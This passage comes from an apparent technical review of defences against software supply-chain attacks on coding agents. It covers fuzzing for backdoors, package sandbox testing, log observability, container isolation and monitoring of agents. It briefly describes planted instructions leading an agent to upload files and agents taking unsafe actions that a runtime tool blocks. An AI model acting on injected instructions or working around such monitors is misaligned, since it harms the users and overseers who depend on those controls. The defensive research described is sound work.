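*Not In My Git Yard* claims that Lily would have prevented the attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. This claim is too strong for ProFTPD if a project runs Lily only once, because a single run caught that backdoor 70% of the time in the commit and 43% in releases. The PHP result is more convincing. The attackers added the backdoor, removed it and then restored it, and Lily caught both additions in 80% of runs without raising an alarm about the removal.

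Most false alarms came from a few changes. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two libsndfile releases that Lily flagged every time, so rerunning it would not have cleared them. Of the 17 on commits, 12 came from four very large merges in PHP. The reports averaged no more than 12 lines for any program, so a person could check most alarms quickly.

Each run used four processor cores for ten minutes. At Datadog's volume of 10,000 pull requests a week, the runs would keep about ten four-core machines busy around the clock and produce about 20 false alarms a week. But a company can use Lily only on code that has a harness, and good harnesses take work to write.

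### Backdoors that Lily could miss

The detection rates apply to backdoors that the fuzzer had a reasonable chance of reaching. Across 337 code changes in 12 of the projects, fuzzing reached on average only about 32% of the changed lines that could run. Modern harnesses came close to full coverage, so a project can reduce this gap. A coverage report also shows which changed lines the fuzzer didn't reach, so a reviewer can read those more carefully.

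Some triggers are practically impossible to guess. The XZ Utils backdoor used a cryptographic check, so random inputs would almost certainly not have activated it. XZ was not among the 13 test cases.

Lily can also detect a backdoor only if it causes an unusual combination of system calls. A planted change that weakens a permission check may not cause one. In PRWeaver's browser-cookie attack, for instance, a thief's login would probably cause the same system calls as the owner's. Lily would also miss an install script added to the date library, because it tests the program and not its installation.

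An attacker could also try to corrupt the saved inputs that Lily uses to define normal behaviour. When the researchers simulated this by adding 100 inputs that triggered the backdoor, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards saved inputs on which the old and new versions behave differently, brought detection back to 90% and 84%, but false alarms rose to about 2.5% and 18%. The researchers suggest using the stricter mode on a random sample of changes, so that an attacker can't count on avoiding it.

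### Testing the functions a program uses

Most packages that an agent installs have no fuzzing harness, and an agent can't spend hours testing each one. In *Preflight*, Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) test only the functions that a particular Python program uses. Their tool finds the calls to each package in the program's code, and GPT-5.4 mini writes a short test that makes those calls. The tool runs the test on the old and new versions of the package in a sandbox, then compares the servers each version tried to contact, the programs it started, and the files and secrets it used.

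The result can differ between two programs that use the same package. Preflight marked the malicious LiteLLM version 1.82.7 as clean for a program that only sent requests to language models, because that program never reached the planted code. It marked the same version as malicious for a program that ran LiteLLM's proxy server. Both results are correct about what each program did, but a company would still want to remove the package from the first program. Preflight's approval covers only the exact program and lockfile it tested, so if a coding agent edits the program, Preflight needs to test it again before the agent runs it.

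Preflight also flagged compromised versions of three other packages. In two of them, Ultralytics and ctx, the malicious behaviour appeared only when the test called the functions that the program used, so agents and scanners that stop after a successful import would have missed it.

The third verdict, on DurableTask, was less well founded. It rested on three suspicious network addresses, but two belonged to the sandbox. Under Preflight's rules, the remaining address was enough to rate the package "suspicious", not "malicious". The sandbox had also blocked internet access, so the package's downloader never fetched its next stage and the test couldn't show what that stage would do. Allowing access might have revealed more, but it would also have let live malware connect to systems outside the sandbox.

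None of 100 harmless packages set off a false alarm, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Jandali and colleagues tested too few attacks to support a general detection rate.

### What logs reveal after installation

If every earlier check fails, logs on the victim's machines may still show the attack. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of an attack such logs reveal. The researchers re-created seven attacks based on real incidents, including malicious npm and PyPI packages, stolen pipeline credentials and a backdoored machine-learning model. They collected 11 kinds of log amid ordinary activity such as web browsing and software updates. In one npm attack, only 51 of 188,270 records contained a known trace of the attacker.

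The researchers then searched the logs for up to four broad steps in each attack, such as installing a package, downloading more code, connecting to an outside server and sending data out. The best single log for each attack showed 39% of the expected steps, and the best pair showed 64%.

That comparison overstates the advantage of pairs, because pairs were available for only three attacks, while the single-log figure covers six. In those three attacks, the best single logs revealed five of 11 steps and the best pairs revealed seven, or 1.4 times as many. Using every available log still revealed only seven. Each of the best pairs combined a record of network connections with a log from the computer, so a team with a limited budget should probably start with those two.

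Across all seven attacks, the full set of logs revealed 13 of 27 steps (48%). But Tan and colleagues later checked the other 14 by hand and found some evidence of each in the victim's logs. Their search rules had missed ten, and four were too ambiguous to classify. With better rules, the same logs might have revealed up to 23 of the 27 steps (85%). The low percentages therefore reflect simple search rules as much as missing records.

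The study groups its failures into three types:

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds no sign of a step | In the attack with stolen pipeline credentials, it found the login but no download or outgoing connection | Logs of requests to the cloud account, and better search rules |
| Nothing links the records of different steps | In an attack based on the one on 3CX, a maker of phone software, the logs showed outside connections but did not tie them to stolen data | A record of which process opened each connection and how much it sent |
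| A record has more than one plausible meaning | In an npm attack, network records suggested a transfer of data but didn't show whether it was theft | Looking at what happened before and after |

When the researchers searched only for the first step of an attack, they flagged 74 periods of harmless activity as suspicious. Requiring evidence of later steps as well cut this to 21 and still caught all seven attacks. But an alarm that waits for later steps may come too late to prevent a theft.

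### Normal and malicious installations on an agent's machine

A coding agent's ordinary work can look much like an attack, so the useful records show which program acted, what it accessed and where it connected.

| Record | Normal installation | Malicious installation | Where they look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | The installer may start a compiler, and both finish | A program started by the package keeps running after installation | Both may start Python or a command shell |
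| Files | The installer writes to the dependency folder and download cache | The package reads login keys or browser data, or adds a startup program or agent hook | The agent may use keys or edit settings for its own task |
| Network | The installer contacts the registry and familiar download sites | The package contacts an unfamiliar server, perhaps after reading a key | Malware can use popular hosting services and encrypted connections |

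In one of Tan and colleagues' simulations, a user installed colorsapi, a Python package with a name one letter away from that of a real one. During installation, the package downloaded an image containing a hidden program, which then ran in memory. Within six minutes, the program had connected to the attacker's server over SSH, a protocol for remote access. It began collecting data more than an hour after the installation. A sandbox that stopped after 10 to 15 minutes, as most automated ones do, could have recorded the SSH connection but not the theft.

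The Python processes received 119 times as much data as they sent, which Tan and colleagues regard as a warning sign. That ratio would be a poor warning sign on a coding agent's machine, because a normal installation also downloads far more than it sends. Python opening an SSH connection to an unknown server is much better evidence. All 73 Python processes also ran from the package's own folder, which would help an investigator connect later activity to the installation.

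A team should expect too many harmless install scripts to investigate every one. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.2% of npm packages have an install script, but a package has 79 dependencies on average. If install scripts were spread evenly among those dependencies, which they probably aren't, about 83% of installations would include at least one (1 − 0.978^79). The team could alert only when an install script reads a key or contacts a server outside an approved list.

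Investigators also need to know whether the agent or a package caused an action. The operating system records which process started which, so if a program reads a key, investigators can often trace that program to an install script. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that also reads the encrypted exchanges between an agent and its model and compares them with the agent's system calls. If a command ran that wasn't in the model's responses, a package may have started it.

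*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) points out that system calls alone don't show the contents of encrypted traffic or whether an action matches what the user wanted. If a planted instruction leads the agent to upload a file, the system call records may look exactly like those of a legitimate request.

### Limiting the damage

Isolation can protect the user even if nobody recognises the planted change. Terok, the system that Vyskočil and colleagues built, runs each of an agent's tasks in a separate container and adds three controls outside it:

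- A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless the user has allowed the destination.
- A vault keeps passwords and keys outside the container. It adds them to approved requests on the way out, so the agent can use a service without seeing its key.
- A separate copy of the repository receives the agent's changes. The user decides which of them to pass on to the real one.

Suppose an agent in this environment installs the date library with the harmless test script. When the script runs, it tries to send its number to the testers' server. The firewall blocks the connection, prompts the user for permission and records the attempt. It is meant to limit damage, but it also gives the user a chance to detect the change. If the user clicks "allow" without questioning why a date library needs internet access, the number reaches the server.

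Each control leaves a gap. An attacker may be able to send stolen data through a site that the firewall allows, such as a code-hosting service. Malicious code in the container can't copy a key from the vault, but it may still be able to use the key to make requests while the container is running. A planted change in the agent's own code reaches the real repository if the user approves it, so this step has all the weaknesses of human review.

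Vyskočil and colleagues' design is not meant to protect against attacks that break out of the container. For stronger separation, Terok can run a task in a small virtual machine, though this option is still experimental. A team also has to test that the restrictions work.

Some tools can block individual actions inside the environment. *ActPlane* (2026) describes one that enforces rules through the operating system and tells the agent why it blocked an action. In a test of 361 tasks, the tool prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It slowed the agent's work by 1.9% to 8.4%. The test measured unsafe actions by agents, so the 74% is not a detection rate for planted packages.

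When an alarm fires, the team has to act faster than the malware. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends preparing a single action that revokes the agent's credentials, stops it, cuts off its network access and ends its open sessions. Teams should rehearse this. Stopping the agent isn't enough, because a thief who has copied a key can keep using it from another computer until somebody revokes it.
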